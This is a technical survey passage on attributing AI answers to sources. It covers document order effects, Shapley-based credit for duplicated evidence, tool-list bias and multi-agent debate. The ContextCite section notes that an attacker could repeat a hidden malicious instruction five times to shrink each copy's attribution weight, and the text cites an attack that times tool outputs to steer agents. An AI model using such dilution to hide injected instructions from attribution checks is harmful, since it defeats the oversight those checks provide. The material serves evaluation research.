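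Suppose a model answers correctly with probability 1 when the relevant document comes first or last among five, and with probability 0 otherwise, and the other documents have no effect. The relevant document's score, averaged over the five positions, is then 0.4. If a user gets a wrong answer from a prompt in which this document was fourth, the average suggests that the model used the document, but its score in that prompt was 0. Explaining the error requires the score for the actual order. Comparing it with the document's scores in the other positions shows that moving the document to first or last would have helped.

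Averages are more useful for evaluating the documents themselves, for instance when deciding which sources to keep in a collection, because the next prompt may present them in a different order. Even OrdShap's entry for a document's actual position is an average, since the other documents are still shuffled. In the original hat sequence, the bag is fourth and its entry is 1.8, but its Shapley value in that sequence is 0.

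A compromise would be to average only over orders that lead to the same answer as the actual order. Zhang and colleagues found that such orders tend to form clusters in the model's internal states. For each question, they recorded the state of the last prompt token in all 120 orders. States that led to different answers were mixed in early layers but separated in later ones. An average within a cluster would still describe several runs, but it wouldn't combine the reasons for a right answer with those for a wrong one.

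### Two studies of shuffled evidence

Two studies shuffled the texts in a prompt and reached apparently opposite conclusions. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, January 2026) reported that attributions evened out. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) reported that the first piece of evidence continued to dominate.

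Randl and colleagues gave three models ten retrieved documents per question. They kept each model's answer fixed and estimated Shapley values from how the answer's probability changed when documents were removed. When the documents were in order of relevance, the earliest ones got the highest scores, but either relevance or position could explain this. When the documents were shuffled, the average scores were about the same throughout the prompt.

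A weak preference for early positions seems to have remained. The researchers also correlated each document's score with its position in the shuffled prompt. Earlier documents scored slightly higher in 17 of 18 combinations of dataset, search system and language model, though the rank correlation never exceeded 0.24. The instructions may have contributed, because they presented the documents as sorted from most to least relevant even when they weren't.

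Yang and colleagues studied conflicting evidence. Their summarisation tasks involved different people with the same name, descriptions at different levels of detail, and opposing views on a question. The table shows the share of total attribution that went to "Evidence 1".

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, original order | Llama-3.1-8B, shuffled | GPT-OSS-20B, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the same name | 69.0% | 59.0% | 55.2% |
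| Levels of detail | 38.4% | 35.3% | 27.4% |
| Opposing views | 35.0% | 47.4% | 46.5% |

The tables have columns for up to six pieces of evidence, but many items have fewer, so an even split would not give each piece a sixth. Items average 2.9 pieces for people with the same name, 5.4 for levels of detail and 4.5 for opposing views. An even split would therefore give the first piece at least 34%, 19% and 22%, respectively. All the shares in the table are above these values, though by less than a comparison with one sixth would suggest.

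The interpretation of the table depends on whether "Evidence 1" after shuffling means the piece that now comes first or the one that originally did. The first meaning would make the result position bias, while the second would mean that the original piece kept its influence after moving, which would suggest that its content explains the influence instead. The paper describes the result as position bias but never states which meaning it uses. The first fits the numbers better. Under the second, the original piece's share would have risen from 35.0% to 47.4% in the task with opposing views after it lost its early position, which is hard to reconcile with a preference for early evidence.

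On this reading, both studies measure the effect of a text's current place in the prompt, so their disagreement needs another explanation. Randl and colleagues suggest that their prompts were short enough for the models to process fully. Their documents averaged roughly 50 to 90 words, or 500 to 900 words per prompt. But Zhang and colleagues found strong order effects with five documents in a similar amount of text, and the summarisation prompts usually contained fewer pieces of evidence than the question-answering ones, so keeping prompts short is not enough to remove position effects.

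The difference in task is a more likely explanation. For many of the questions in the January study, a few documents contained the answer and the rest were irrelevant, and scores were either high or close to zero. If a model can find the relevant document anywhere, shuffling spreads the high scores evenly over all positions. In the September study, every piece of evidence was relevant, but the model had to write a short summary, so it had to leave something out, and the order could influence what it kept. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same models the same texts for both tasks.

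The January study used the answering model's own probabilities, while the September study used the probability that a separate one-billion-parameter model assigned to the summary. That model also reads the evidence in order, so its position bias could affect the scores. Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement on the original order with two other scoring models. The ranking of the tested models barely changed, but this doesn't rule out a bias that all three scoring models share.

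A table like OrdShap's, with a row for each text and a column for each position, would show whether a text matters because it comes first or because of its content. Averages by position show whether early positions have an advantage, and averages by text show whether some texts dominate regardless of position.

### Training against order sensitivity

Training can also make the model itself less sensitive to order. Chen and colleagues train a small second network to propose the orders that are hardest for the language model, and train the language model to handle them. This improved average and worst-case performance on new tasks. Zhang and colleagues use the clusters of internal states to collect the different answers a model gives for the same documents, then train it to prefer the correct one.

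Their training reduced the rate of wrong answers caused by reordering from 50.8% to 28.3% when the relevant document came first, but only from 84.4% to 73.0% when it came last. Average accuracy on three question sets rose by about seven percentage points for LLaMA-3-8B. Neither method guarantees that the order won't affect the model's answers, and even a model with almost constant answers can have fragile explanations, as was the case for the almost invariant image models.

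### An order-blind architecture

Set-LLM builds the guarantee into the model. Egressy and Stühmer convert an existing language model in four steps:

1. They remove the ordinary position numbers.
2. They remove the causal mask from the prompt, so that all its tokens can attend to one another. The model still generates its response from left to right.
3. They add new position numbers that restart at the same value for each element of a set.
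4. They add a mask that stops tokens in one element from attending to tokens in another element of the same set.

The first two steps remove all order, including the order of words within a sentence, and the last two restore only the order that matters. Suppose a prompt starts with six tokens of instructions, numbered 0 to 5, followed by two documents of three tokens each. The tokens in each document get the numbers 6, 7 and 8. The text after the documents continues at 12, as it would in ordinary numbering.

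The mask is needed as well as the new position numbers. Suppose we swap the last words of the documents "Alice likes tea" and "Bob likes jam" to get "Alice likes jam" and "Bob likes tea". Both versions contain the same words with the same position numbers, so if all tokens can attend to one another, the model can't distinguish them. With the mask, "tea" can attend directly to "Alice" but not "Bob" in the first version, and to "Bob" but not "Alice" in the second.

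The proof of invariance follows the tokens through one attention layer. Let X be the table of token representations, with one row per token, and let P be the matrix that reorders the rows when two documents swap places. The position numbers move with the tokens, so the new table is PX. Whether two tokens may attend to each other depends only on which documents they belong to, so the mask moves with them too. The table of attention weights A therefore becomes PAPᵀ. With W as the layer's matrix of learned weights, the new output is

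(PAPᵀ)(PX)W = P(AXW),

because PᵀP is the identity. The output is the old output with its rows reordered, so the layer is equivariant. The other operations inside the model treat each token separately and preserve this property. The response tokens attend to all the documents through weighted sums, so the answer is the same for every order.

Egressy and Stühmer tested five base models with one to eight billion parameters on four multiple-choice benchmarks, treating the answer options as the set. Random-order accuracy is the average over the possible orders of the options. Adversarial-order accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every tested order. A model that answers a question correctly in 23 of 24 orders gets 96% of the credit for it in random-order accuracy and none in adversarial-order accuracy. The two measures must agree for an order-blind model,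 because it answers each question correctly in all orders or in none. Set-LLM matched or outperformed the base models in random order and clearly outperformed them in adversarial order.

Taking a majority vote over all orders also makes any model order-blind, without changing its weights. But this takes 24 runs for four options and 120 for five documents, while Set-LLM needs one. Exact invariance still requires higher numerical precision, because computers round sums slightly differently when the terms are in a different order.

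With an order-blind model, the scores for the actual run and for the average over orders are the same. (Documents that repeat each other still have to share credit, which is a separate problem.)

However, the conversion changes the attention mechanism so much that the model needs further training. People who can only access a model through a company's interface therefore can't convert it. In the experiments, fine-tuning took between one and four hours on one processor for each model and benchmark. An explanation of the converted model also can't account for the original model's answers, because the two are different models.

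The set also must not contain labels that reveal an order. Egressy and Stühmer removed the numbering from the options in one benchmark for this reason. A system that cites sources by position, such as "document 2", would need names that stay with the documents when their order changes.

The mask also limits how the model can compare documents. If one report corrects a figure in another, the tokens of the correction can't attend directly to the original figure. The model can combine information from the two reports only through the surrounding text, such as the question, or while writing its response. Multiple-choice options are short and often make sense separately, so the experiments don't show how much this would harm answers that depend on several long or conflicting documents.

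## Dividing credit among copies of the same evidence

A company's annual report may state its profit in a table, repeat the figure in the summary and show it in a chart. If a language model reads the report and gives the profit correctly, deleting any one of these copies will probably leave the answer unchanged. Each copy then has a leave-one-out score of zero, like the two 3s under maximum pooling, although the answer depends on the fact they share. Repetition causes this problem, so an order-blind model has it too.

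### Masking one copy or all of them

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how common copies of the same evidence are in benchmarks of long visual documents. These benchmarks mark one or a few regions of a document, called the gold evidence, as the source of each answer. For a question about the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections, the gold evidence is a chart on page 7, but the same value, 92%, also appears in the text of that page and in a chart and a sentence on page 34. In the main test sample, 19.5% of questions had such a copy outside the gold evidence. The rate was about half for financial reports and zero for tutorial slides. The true overall rate may be closer to a third, because the annotating language model missed some copies that human reviewers found.

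In the masking experiment, the researchers gave four models six pages at a time. The pages always included the gold evidence and, for 56 facts, at least one copy on another page. The researchers used gray boxes to cover the gold evidence, every known copy, or random lines of the same total area. For the one model that read only text, they replaced each masked line with a placeholder. The table covers questions that the model answered correctly with nothing masked and whose evidence had a copy. The fourth column gives the share of answers that stayed correct with the gold evidence masked but became wrong with every copy masked. A test that masks a single region misses that these answers depend on the fact.

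| Model | Still correct, gold masked | Still correct, all masked | Dependence missed | Dependence missed, test sample only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% | 55% | 55% (6 of 11) |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% | 46% | 54% (7 of 13) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% | 41% | 43% (6 of 14) |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 76% | 20% | 56% | 40% (4 of 10) |

The last column matters because the researchers selected many of the facts for this experiment from outside the test sample. The range of 40 to 55% is based on very few answers, but random masks changed only 4 to 10% of answers. Two models failed a validity check because, after the gold evidence was masked, they still answered too many control questions for which there was no known copy of the evidence. In most of those cases, the fact was still somewhere in the input. Unmasked copies like these make the measured effect smaller because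 the answer stays correct even when all known copies are masked.

Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that masking studies often merge. Masking one region tests whether that region is necessary, and masking every copy tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test can identify which copy the model used. This matters in practice because some systems mask the region a model cites and withhold the answer if masking doesn't change it. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the gold evidence, this rule would withhold 86% of its correct answers to questions whose evidence has a copy, compared with 16% for the controls.

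### What a sparse fit does with two equivalent sources

Removing sources in random combinations can reveal dependence that single removals miss. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use this approach to find the sentences that led a model to make a particular statement:

1. Delete a random selection of sentences from the context, keeping each with probability ½.
2. Compute the probability p that the model would still produce the original statement, and convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit.
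3. After repeating this n times, fit a linear model, b + Σ wᵢvᵢ, to the log-odds. Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if not.
4. Use the weights wᵢ as the scores.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty λ Σ |wᵢ| to the squared error and so sets many weights to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify this by showing that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. Sparsity also reduces computation. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

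Now suppose sentences A and B state the same fact. The log-odds are 4 if at least one is present and 0 if both are missing. Without the penalty, and with all four combinations equally common, the best fit has b = 1 and a weight of 2 for each sentence. Both get credit, unlike in leave-one-out. But the fit predicts 1, 3 and 5 for zero, one and two sentences, when the true values are 0, 4 and 4. More deletions would not remove this error, because a sum of separate effects cannot represent a case where either sentence is enough by itself.

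The method deletes A and B independently, so LASSO's penalty shrinks both weights equally. It doesn't automatically keep one and drop the other, as LASSO is known to do with two variables that always change together. With few deletions, however, one sentence can get more weight by chance. If the sample happens to include A alone, both and neither, but never B alone, weights of 4 for A and 0 for B fit the data perfectly. With 32 deletions, the sample is very unlikely to miss a combination entirely, but uneven counts can still make the weights unequal.

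The problem grows with more copies because a sentence affects the output only when all its equivalents are missing. Each weight is 1 with three equivalent sentences and 0.25 with five. A penalty strong enough to remove weights of 0.25 would drop all five sentences, and the explanation would omit the fact the answer depends on. This could also matter for security. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in the context, ContextCite ranked the instruction first more than 95% of the time. By the same arithmetic, an attacker who included five copies of an instruction could cut the weight of each to a sixteenth of what a single copy would get.

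Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on the text-only model with 128 random deletions of text blocks. The best-ranked gold block had an average rank of 2.7 when the fact had no copy and 13 when it had one. With a copy present, gold blocks scored about a third as high as in the controls. The copies' combined score was about the same as that of a gold block in the controls, which suggests that the method split the credit among them. The rankings were unstable, with a correlation of only 0.46 between the scores from 64 and 128 deletions, so the averages are more reliable than any single explanation.

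### How copying changes Shapley values

If A and B each suffice for an answer worth 1, whichever is added first contributes the full value, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Adding an exact copy of A makes three equivalent sources with 1/3 each. The owner of A now gets 2/3 of the credit, and the owner of B drops from 1/2 to 1/3 even though B hasn't changed.

The effect depends on how the sources combine:

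| How A and B support the answer | Leave-one-out score of each | Shapley value of each | Total for A's owner after copying A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Each supplies half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

In the last row, copying A reduces its owner's total credit, because B remains irreplaceable and its value rises to 2/3. Copying therefore benefits an owner when sources compete to supply the same information.

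Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove a general version. A game is submodular if a player's contribution never grows when more players are already present. If a player in such a game makes one copy of itself, and the copy adds nothing once the original is present, the two together never have a lower Shapley value than the original had alone. This is because only the first of the two to arrive can contribute, having two makes an early arrival more likely, and early arrivals contribute more. In one of their examples, a player contributes 3 on average when it arrives first, 2 when second and 1 when third, which gives a value of 2. Copying itself once raises its total to 7/3.

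The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every group of other players, rather than to every order of arrival. Han and colleagues prove that copying a source once doesn't change its owner's total under this value. In the example with A and B, all three sources get 1/4 after A is copied, so A's owner keeps 1/2. But the share of B's owner falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the values no longer add up to 1. ContextCite's weights without the penalty are Banzhaf values of the log-odds, which is why the weights of two equivalent sentences added up to the full effect of 4, but those of five added up to only 1.25.

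### Whether the larger share is a fault

The Shapley values of 1/3 are correct in the sense that they treat the three interchangeable sources equally. They cause problems when someone uses them to pay publishers or decide which documents to keep.

In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) propose such payments for documents that contribute to AI-written summaries. They argue that Shapley values discourage redundancy because each of many similar documents gets little. Each document does get little, but an owner who supplies several of them can still gain in total. They also argue that publishers would find it hard to manipulate a system whose search method is secret. Secrecy gives limited protection, since a publisher can profit from copying without knowing how the search works, provided the system retrieves the copies.

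Their method, Cluster Shapley, groups documents whose embeddings (numerical summaries of their meaning) are close together, treats each group as one player, and splits the group's value equally among its members. If A and its copy form one group and B is separate, each group gets 1/2. The two copies then get 1/4 each, so A's owner gains nothing by copying. But if B is similar enough to join the group, all three documents get 1/3 and A's owner gets 2/3 again. The owner could also get 2/3 by rewording the copy until it falls outside the group. The remedy therefore depends on a distance threshold to separate copying from independent reporting of the same fact, and similar wording is weak evidence for either.

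Ye and Yoganarasimhan introduced the groups to save computation, not to prevent copying. With eight product reviews per query, an exact calculation requires summaries of 255 combinations, while four groups require 15. They judge the method by how closely it matches exact Shapley values. By that standard, giving the copies 1/4 instead of 1/3 is an error, though someone who wants protection against copying would count it as an improvement.

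A more basic objection is that a fully replaceable member of a group can have a positive Shapley value, because Shapley values divide the group's reward and do not measure whether a member could be removed without loss. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) proves this for AI models that could replace one another, and the table above shows the same limitation for documents. The Shapley values are 1/2 in all three rows, so one cannot tell from them whether A and B repeat, supplement or require each other. Leave-one-out scores differ between the rows, but deleting every document with a score of zero would lose the answer in the first row.

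This limitation affects most Shapley scores for retrieved text. Randl and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

### MaxShapley and the best source for each point

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, build overlap into the definition of a source's worth. A language model divides the finished answer into key points and scores how well each source i supports each point j, which gives a number vᵢⱼ. The worth of a group of sources I is

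U(I) = Σⱼ wⱼ max vᵢⱼ,

where the maximum runs over the sources in I and wⱼ is the weight of point j. A second source that supports a point equally well adds nothing.

The sum lets the program compute Shapley values for each point separately, and the maximum makes that step easy. It sorts the scores and divides each increase equally among the sources that reach it. Suppose A and B support a point with scores of 0.9 and C with 0.3. All three sources share the first 0.3, and A and B share the remaining 0.6:

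| Source | Support score | Credit | Credit after A is copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.275 |
| Copy of A | 0.9 | – | 0.275 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.275 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.075 |

Using the maximum keeps the total at 0.9, but A's owner now receives 0.55 instead of 0.4, even though Patel and colleagues say that the maximum avoids over-rewarding near-duplicates. Han and colleagues' theorem predicts this increase, since they give a sum of maxima as an example of a submodular game.

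MaxShapley takes little compute because it never reruns the answering model on subsets of the sources. Patel and colleagues tested it on 295 questions from three datasets, with six sources per question. They measured the Jaccard overlap between its top-ranked sources and those that human annotators had marked as relevant. On MuSiQUE, whose questions require two facts, the overlap was 0.88, and MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens that exact Shapley values required. KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar accuracy. MaxShapley's rankings agreed strongly with exact Shapley values on two datasets and moderately on the third, MS MARCO, whose sources were sometimes confusing even to people.

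These tests measure whether a source supports the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this corroborative attribution, as opposed to contributive attribution, which identifies what caused the model to give the answer. If a model answered from memory and ignored its sources, MaxShapley would still credit any source that supported the answer. That may be acceptable for deciding how to pay publishers, but it doesn't explain the model's behaviour.

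The scores can also depend on position. In 30 MuSiQUE questions with exactly two relevant sources, the Jaccard overlap was 0.12 higher when those sources came first than when all sources were shuffled. Finding one of the two gives an overlap of 1/3 and finding both gives 1, so the gain is equivalent to finding the second source in about five more questions. Patel and colleagues now shuffle the sources before each call to the language model, so no source has a lasting advantage, but two identical texts can still get different scores in a single run.

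### Treating equivalent sources as a group

A report could list equivalent sources together with a note that any one is enough, much as Xu and colleagues report whole orbits of tied bonds. In the annual report example, this means listing the table, the summary and the chart as one piece of evidence. The reader would then know that the answer depends on the profit figure and that no single passage is necessary. Software can compute the symmetries of a molecule exactly, but deciding whether two passages state the same fact takes judgment.

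Removing the group together tests whether the answer really depends on it. Yuan and colleagues automated this with a vision-language model. The model writes down the fact in the gold region, along with its key numbers and phrases. A search finds other passages that might contain the fact, and the model checks whether each one establishes it alone. The program then masks all accepted passages at once. A simpler rule masks every text block that contains one of the key phrases. The table shows how many answers stayed correct:

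| Masked text | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-4B, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold evidence only | 86% | 77% | 76% |
| Gold evidence and verified copies | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gold evidence and every block with a key phrase | 21% | 19% | 8% |
| Every annotated copy | 24% | 23% | 20% |

The key-phrase rule removes the answer most thoroughly, but it masks three times as much area as the verified method. It also made the model wrong on 9.5% of the control questions it had answered correctly, versus 3.3% for the verified method. A number like "41%" can appear in many places with unrelated meanings. The verified method is more selective but misses many copies. Across whole documents, it found only 55% of the pages with copies, even after a reviewer credited it with copies that the original annotation had missed.

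Annotating every location of a fact in advance avoids this search and makes evaluations fairer. Yuan and colleagues rescored four search systems, accepting any equivalent page as correct. On questions whose evidence also appeared on another page, the systems' rate of ranking a correct page first rose by 13 to 24 percentage points. Among 91 systems ranked by their citations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th, and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B rose from 20th to 4th. The original scoring had favoured systems that cited every copy over those that cited one sufficient source.

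Annotation is expensive and only covers documents that someone has already studied, so it suits benchmarks better than everyday use. Benchmarks that choose their evidence by masking one region at a time can hide the problem of copied evidence. One such benchmark kept only 37% of the questions whose evidence had a copy, compared with 68% of the rest, so it under-represents the cases in which masking a single region is least reliable.

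### When copies stop being interchangeable

Exact copies are interchangeable to a model except for their position, but paraphrases may not be. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested this with questions about invented events, so models could not answer from memory. Another language model had confirmed that each original document was enough to answer its question.

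| Evidence in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| One document | 72.6% | 68.9% |
| One paraphrase of it | 66.9% | 66.7% |
| Five exact copies | 72.1% | 68.2% |
| Five paraphrases | 71.6% | 67.7% |
| Five documents of different genres | 87.8% | 80.1% |
| One encyclopedia article | 84.6% | 82.4% |
| One social media post | 61.9% | 58.1% |

The last two rows come from a larger set of questions. A single paraphrase did worse than the original, perhaps because rewording lost or obscured details. Documents of different genres differed far more, although each contained enough information for a strong reader. An encyclopedia article and a social media post that state the same fact are therefore not interchangeable for these models, so an explanation that splits credit equally between them would be wrong.

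Ross and colleagues attribute the gain from five genres to diversity, but it may have a simpler explanation. Every five-genre set includes an encyclopedia article, and one such article alone did almost as well as the full set for Llama and slightly better for Gemma. The gain remained when the researchers excluded documents that contained the answer's wording, but an encyclopedia article may be easier to use for other reasons. Comparing the five documents with the best single document for each question would help distinguish the two explanations.

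Repetition can also matter when sources disagree. According to earlier studies that Ross and colleagues review, models can treat repeated claims as a consensus, even when all the repetitions come from one source. Suppose a model follows the majority, and two copies of A outvote a contradictory source C. Deleting either copy creates a tie and may change the answer, so each copy can now have a large leave-one-out score. Han and colleagues' theorem no longer applies, because the second copy adds something the first did not.

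Sources with equal influence on a model may differ in reliability. A model may give the same answer from a company's audited accounts as from an anonymous post that repeats the figure. Equal scores then describe the model correctly, but a reader who wants to check the answer should open the accounts. Similarly, two newspapers that reprint one agency report do not provide the independent confirmation that two separate investigations would. Patel and colleagues suggest an optional bonus for points that several sources support, but warn that it should not apply to reprints and minor rewrites. Listing the origin of each source in a group would let readers judge reliability themselves while the score measures only influence.

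## Crediting tool outputs and messages between agents

An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as a search engine and often exchanging messages with other agents. Its record lists the calls, results and messages in the order the software stored them. One part of the record can cause another, whereas copies of a fact in a document all exist before the model starts to read. Part of the order is arbitrary. If an agent asks three shops for a price at the same time, the results may arrive in any order, but each result must come after its call and each reply after its question.

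Mathematicians call this a partial order because it fixes which event comes first for some pairs but not others. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that the same agents can have different effects if they act in a different order, so a question about what happens when only some of them take part must also specify the order.

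### Six valid orders out of 24

Suppose three parallel calls return prices of 20, 25 and 30 pounds for a lamp, and another agent then writes a summary. These four events can be ordered in 24 ways, but the summary draws on all three prices and so must come last. Only the six orders of the three prices are therefore valid.

A method that averages over all orders, as OrdShap does for documents, would include those 18 impossible histories. Software could construct them by moving the finished summary earlier, so that the model reads a summary of prices that no tool has returned yet, or by rerunning the summarising agent at the earlier point, with only the prices that precede it. Suppose the software reruns the agent, and the summary is worth one point for each price it covers. The summary scores 3 in every valid order. Over all 24 orders, including the 18 that never occur in the real workflow,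 it has 0, 1, 2 or 3 prices before it equally often, so its average score is only 1.5.

The Shapley formula also averages over orders, but these are orders in which parts join a hypothetical group. The constraint should apply to the order of events in the record, not to the order of joining. Suppose the answer is right only if all three prices and the summary are present. Averaged over all 24 orders of joining, each of the four gets 1/4 of the credit. If the summary always had to join last, it would complete the group every time and get all the credit, even though the answer also depends on each price.

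Valid reorderings also don't always form a mathematical group. For example, two questions and their replies, Q₁, R₁, Q₂, R₂, have six valid orders. Swapping the second and third entries gives Q₁, Q₂, R₁, R₂, which is valid. But the same swap turns Q₁, Q₂, R₂, R₁ into Q₁, R₂, Q₂, R₁, which is invalid because R₂ comes before Q₂. Proofs that rely on a symmetry group therefore don't apply directly. If we average over all six valid orders, each event's score still doesn't depend on which one the software stored, because the average always covers the same six orders.

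This recommendation is based on an analogy with sets, but researchers have directly measured how tool lists, speaking order and visible identities affect agents.

### Order and names in a list of tools

An agent usually chooses a tool from a list whose order means nothing. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, studied this choice under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. For each tool, the model sees a server name, a tool name, a description and the accepted parameters. The researchers varied one of these at a time across five models and five tasks, and balanced the tools' positions in the list. All five models picked the first-listed tool in 92 to 100% of trials when the task was placing an order and the two tools differed only in server name or tool name.

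To separate the two influences, Li and colleagues assume that the probability of choosing the tool in position i is proportional to

exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ),

where xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the more common form of the name and 0 if it has the rarer one. The number β then measures the effect of the name, and γᵢ measures the effect of the position. An effect of β multiplies the odds of a choice by e^β. Among the statistically clear effects, the median size was 1.48 for server names, which multiplies the odds by about 4.4, and 3.82 for parameters, which multiplies them by about 46.

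The effects of names had no consistent direction. On the task of filing an issue in a software project, the more common server name had an effect of +7.12 for GPT-5.4 mini and −2.29 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Parameters had more consistent effects. Renaming an email tool's recipient field from "to" to "recipient_id" cut the tool's share of choices to between 1 and 10% against an otherwise equivalent tool. When a request asked for a copy to a second person and only one tool had a field for it, all five models chose that tool even when it came second. Position therefore decided the choice mainly when little else distinguished the tools.

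*Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect for two identical listings. Two small models each chose the first-listed tool more often, by 72 percentage points (86% against 14% if the model always chose one of the two). The preference reversed for one of these models when one listing contained praise but stated a limit too small for the request; it then favoured the second position by 71 points. A correction that assumes a fixed bonus for first place would therefore fail.

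*BiasBusters* (2025) controls for order by running each query under five rotations of a five-tool list, which puts every tool in every position once. These are only five of the 120 possible orders, and a tool keeps the same neighbours in all of them except where the list wraps around. Rotation therefore balances position but not the effect of being listed next to a particular competitor. The same check can be used when explaining why an agent chose a tool. If the agent keeps choosing whichever tool is listed first as the list rotates, the choice should not be credited to the tool's description.

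The order in which results arrive may also matter. *ChronosAttack* (2026) studies attackers who control when tools finish, so that early results can shape an agent's provisional choices before later ones arrive. Work on retrieved documents is the best guide to how large the effect of order is for an ordinary agent that receives several results together, but it is only an analogy.

### The advantage of speaking first

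In a sequential debate, agents answer one after another, and each reads what the others have written so far. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested whether the first speaker has an advantage. Each debate had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, and the stronger model spoke either before or after both weaker ones. Each agent spoke once per round for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers decided the outcome. The experiment covered ten pairs of models and 798 questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks.

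The researchers also asked each model to answer alone. They then looked at the questions where the strong and weak models' solo answers differed and the debate ended with one of those two answers, about 45% of the total. The strong agent's influence is the share of these debates that ended with its solo answer. It was 58.83% when the strong agent spoke last and 79.84% when it spoke first. Accuracy rose by much less, from 66.43% to 68.78%. The strong models alone reached 62.32%, so the debates helped in either order.

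The gain in influence was about 0.4 points smaller for each extra point of difference between the paired models' accuracies when they answered alone. The gain in accuracy showed no such trend.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speaking first. The weak agents always speak one after the other, so a strong agent that speaks last sees two messages that may already agree. Letting the strong agent speak between the weak ones would help separate the advantage of speaking first from the pressure of a majority.

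Influence is also a poor measure of how much an agent helped. When Xu and colleagues told the last-speaking strong agent to be less agreeable, its influence rose to 68.38% and accuracy rose to 68.08%. When they also told the weak agents to be more agreeable, the strong agent's influence rose to 71.43%, but accuracy fell to 67.23%. The weak agents evidently contributed something useful that was lost when they became more agreeable, and a method that credits whichever agent's answer prevails would miss that contribution.

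The effect of speaking order can also fade. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, ran debates between a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent in all six speaking orders. Order had a statistically significant effect on attitudes in the debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three agents leaned further right in the early rounds if the Republican spoke first, and further left if the Democrat did. After ten rounds and closing statements, attitudes were mostly the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first. These debates had no correct answer, and another language model scored the attitudes, so the findings don't contradict the result on multiple-choice questions. They do suggest that a first-speaker advantage depends on the task and the length of the debate.

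### Moving a message or changing when an agent speaks

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found the opposite pattern, in which later viewpoints carried more weight. In their debates, all agents first answer independently, then each receives a list of the others' answers and answers again. The researchers sorted this list so that the correct answers came first or last.

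With ten agents and one round of debate, putting the correct answers last improved accuracy on two reasoning tasks by 22.8% for Qwen2.5-3B and by 3.2 to 4.0% for GPT-4o-mini. This ordering requires knowing the correct answers, so it only measures the effect of position. For practical use, Zhang and colleagues put the majority answer last, which improved accuracy on logical deduction by 8.8% for Qwen2.5-3B.

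The two studies changed different things. Reordering finished messages keeps their content the same, so it tests how much each position influences a reader, as in the experiments on retrieved documents. Changing the speaking order also changes what the agents write, because later speakers respond to earlier ones. Both results can be true. The last message in a list may influence a reader most, while the first speaker in a conversation gains influence because everyone else builds on its answer. The studies also used different models and tasks, so the best test would apply both changes to the same agents.

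An explanation can be badly wrong if it confuses the effect of deleting a message from a finished debate with the effect of rerunning the debate without the agent that wrote it. Suppose a strong agent would answer 12 alone and two weak agents would each answer 15. The strong agent speaks first and writes 12, and both weak agents adopt its answer. The finished record then contains three messages that support 12. Reordering them changes nothing important, and deleting the strong agent's message leaves two others with the same answer, so its leave-one-out score is likely to be zero. But if the debate is rerun without the strong agent, the weak agents answer 15, which shows that the strong agent determined the original outcome.

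Deleting a finished message measures how much the final reader's output depended on that text. Rerunning the system without the agent measures how much the agent affected everything that followed, but it takes more compute and gives less stable results, because every later message may change for reasons unrelated to the removed agent.

### Agent names as labels

An agent's name can be as arbitrary as a node's number in a graph. If two agents have the same instructions and tools, and names don't affect the models' behaviour, then by relabelling consistency, swapping "Agent 1" and "Agent 2" throughout the record should swap their scores and change nothing else.

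Agents respond to visible identities. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) found that hiding which agent had written each response generally reduced harmful changes of answer more than helpful ones. The effect of identity persisted with more agents and accumulated over longer debates. In the political debates, the agents' attitudes changed when they learned each other's gender. Female Democrat agents, for example, moved further left when they debated male agents. But neutral agents, which were not told which partisan ran on the same underlying model as they did, did not move towards that partisan.

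Some names, such as "Verifier" and "Writer", indicate to other agents what an agent is supposed to do, so swapping them changes the meaning of the record. A fair test of labels would swap only neutral names, and only between agents with the same role.

### Credit from the record of a single run

Jiang and colleagues avoid reruns by computing credit from one record. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model identifies the pieces of information in the final output that earned points.
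2. It traces each piece back to the earlier information it came from and notes which agent made each link.
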